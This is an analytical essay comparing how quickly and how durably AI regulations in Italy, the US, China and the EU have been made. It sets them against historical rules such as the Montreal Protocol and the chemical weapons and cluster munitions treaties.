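The Garante lost because it was too slow to impose the fine. It opened the penalty proceedings only 20 days before Ireland recognised the subsidiary, and it could have imposed a fine until then under the court's reasoning. Its emergency order took 120 days and changed the product, but the fine took almost two years and has so far achieved nothing.

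Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "one fine, zero survivors". That leaves out the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika. In July 2026 the Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, but only €158,000, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). All of these cases rest on data protection law.

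### The American order and the 53% score

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. His party had promised to do so in its 2024 platform. By then federal agencies had finished most of the tasks with deadlines, and some of their work survived. The AI Safety Institute, for example, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the Commerce Department had only proposed the regulation that would have required regular reports from developers of the largest models, so the order's main requirement for companies ended before it became routine.

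Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely a new government is to change course. The same applies to an executive order that never becomes a statute.

Trump did not cancel the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on how well they had kept these promises. The average score was 53%.

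The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

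The 53% that Andersson Sundén and colleagues call "average compliance" measures how much public proof of compliance they found. A zero means they found none, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The lowest score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks, which limits the average to about 21%.

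The scoring could also be generous. Eight companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those points, the overall average falls to 50%.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, for instance, but doing so also advertises the models. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The first group included most of the largest developers, which had more staff for safety work and more reason to publish it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as success and require companies to publish proof.

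### China: hundreds of filings and few visible penalties

China has applied its rules to far more services than Italy has. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the authorities. In practice, it needs their approval before launch. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had counted 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year.

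These filings are good evidence that companies comply, but weaker evidence that their models are safe. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass and still help someone write malicious software. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

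Penalties are harder to count. The draft measures included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but the final text dropped them. Officials instead apply older laws or, where those don't cover a violation, can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website and suspended its writing function for 15 days. A national campaign in 2025 took action against more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase, but that total covers many kinds of violation, so it isn't a count of penalties under the 2023 measures.

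China has since added to its rules, including a requirement that companies label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. Its measures were among the earliest and have lasted, though a government without competitive elections is rarely replaced by one that would repeal them.

### What the EU postponed

The Commission proposed the EU's amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed them on 8 July 2026. The EU took less than eight months to amend the AI Act, compared with 38 months to adopt it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July. The first of the postponed duties would have applied six days later.

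| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for high-risk systems will have effects beyond 2027 because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Hiring software launched in autumn 2027 can stay exempt for years, but under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

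Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also barred companies from selling AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers general systems too if they can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

### Why the EU changed its law

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. First, technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, and the standards are supposed to set out how companies can demonstrate this. The Commission had originally asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025. Second, member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

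Industry pressure was considerable, though it is not among the official reasons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues mention that dozens of companies asked Brussels for a delay in 2025. The Commission ruled out a pause that July, then proposed one in November. The standards were late, so the Commission might have done this without the lobbying. However, late standards cannot explain some of the other changes. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. Medium-sized companies get lower maximum fines, and machinery makers will follow separate rules. The law's stated reason for these changes is the burden on business, which the companies had complained about.

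The new prohibition is the best example of learning from evidence. The law refers to the widespread use, since the EU adopted the Act, of "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of such images. The EU adopted its ban about six months later, and the ban applied 11 months after the Grok incident. DeepNude, an app that made the same kind of images, dates from 2019, seven years before the ban.

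Elsewhere, the reasons were different. A change of government ended the American order, and a dispute over jurisdiction ended the Italian fine.

### Premature drafting or sensible adjustment?

Critics can argue that the EU legislated before it was ready. It set dates for duties before the standards needed to define them in practice existed. It also had to rewrite the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a product counts as high-risk, because the original was unclear. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) called the agreement on the amendments the first real political acknowledgement that the Act had created major problems for companies in regulated sectors. Schwab and colleagues report that the policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks the Act has faltered and that its enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile.

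Defenders reply that the EU changed the timetable but kept the law. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, stresses that the risk-based approach remains. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendments as a broad pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's AI Office gained powers to inspect premises and fine companies over systems built on their own models. Legislators also set fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, rejecting the Commission's proposal to make them depend on when the standards were ready.

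The critics are right about the Act's timetable, though its defenders are right about its structure. Writing standards for a new field is slow, and legislators could have allowed for that in 2024. The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protection for another 16 months. If the high-risk duties apply in December 2027 as planned, the Omnibus will look like a correction. A second postponement would make Leicht's view much more convincing.

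### Speed and success in other fields

The AI cases don't show a clear link between speed and durability. China's measures came 76 days before the American order and lasted longer, while the much slower AI Act has survived in part. Older rules don't show a clear link either. The next table adds three cases to those from the earlier technologies and lists them from fastest to slowest.

| Rule | Counted from | Years | Result |
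|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Trinity test | 1 | Secrecy failed within three years; Congress rewrote the law after eight |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Easier method, 1973 | 3 | Laboratories complied, but the danger proved small |
| Section 230, 1996 | The web, 1991 | 4.5 | Lasted, but Congress has struggled to revise it |
| Ban on using chemical weapons, 1925 | First large gas attack, 1915 | 10 | Several governments broke it |
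| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Scientific warning, 1974 | 13 | Succeeded, after governments tightened it |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Use in the Second World War | More than 60 | Members complied, but major military powers stayed out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | First large gas attack, 1915 | 78 | Members destroyed their declared stocks; some violations |

The ozone treaty is the clearest success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after that warning, but only 28 months after British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Even this case can be called slow or fast, depending on the starting date.

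The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. The protocol made such changes easier because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Nearly all production of the controlled gases has since stopped. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. The early treaty was inadequate, but it worked because governments could strengthen it and had only a few large producers to deal with, which could develop substitutes.

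The same technology can have both a quick rule and a slow one, as chemical weapons did. The 1925 treaty banned the use of these weapons but let countries keep them, and it had no inspectors. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The 1993 convention banned possession as well and created an international body to inspect members. In 2023 that body confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The later treaty has done better, though it may have been possible only because the earlier one had made these weapons disreputable.

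Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Armies used them for more than 60 years before governments banned them, but the negotiations were fast. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of countries left the deadlocked talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2007. These countries agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and included campaign groups. They signed the treaty in December 2008.

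Wan and colleagues say the Convention on Cluster Munitions has 111 signatories. The UN's records list 108, so the larger figure is probably the number of full members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their current war. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Members have still made some progress by destroying nearly 1.5 million of these weapons, although the largest arsenals remain. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

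### Why seven rules cannot settle the question

The table doesn't show that slow rules work better, even though its clearest success took 13 years. Replacing cluster munitions with the early ban on blinding lasers would make early action look better. All these cases are famous, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out.

There are also too few cases to tell whether speed affects success. The seven rules cover only six technologies, since two of them concern chemical weapons. If someone scored the success of each technology's rules and found zero correlation with speed, the usual 95% confidence interval for six independent cases would still run from about −0.8 to 0.8. Speed could be very helpful, very harmful or irrelevant. Reliably detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 cases, chosen without knowing the results.

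Even with 85 cases, causes other than speed could explain the results. Available substitutes helped the ozone treaty, whereas the ban on cluster munitions covered weapons that some armies still wanted. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, judges that conditions for cooperation on AI are worse than they were in successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, but if they are roughly right, an AI treaty could fail however quickly governments wrote it. A fair test would have to compare quick and slow rules for technologies about equally hard to control, and score the results by the same standard.
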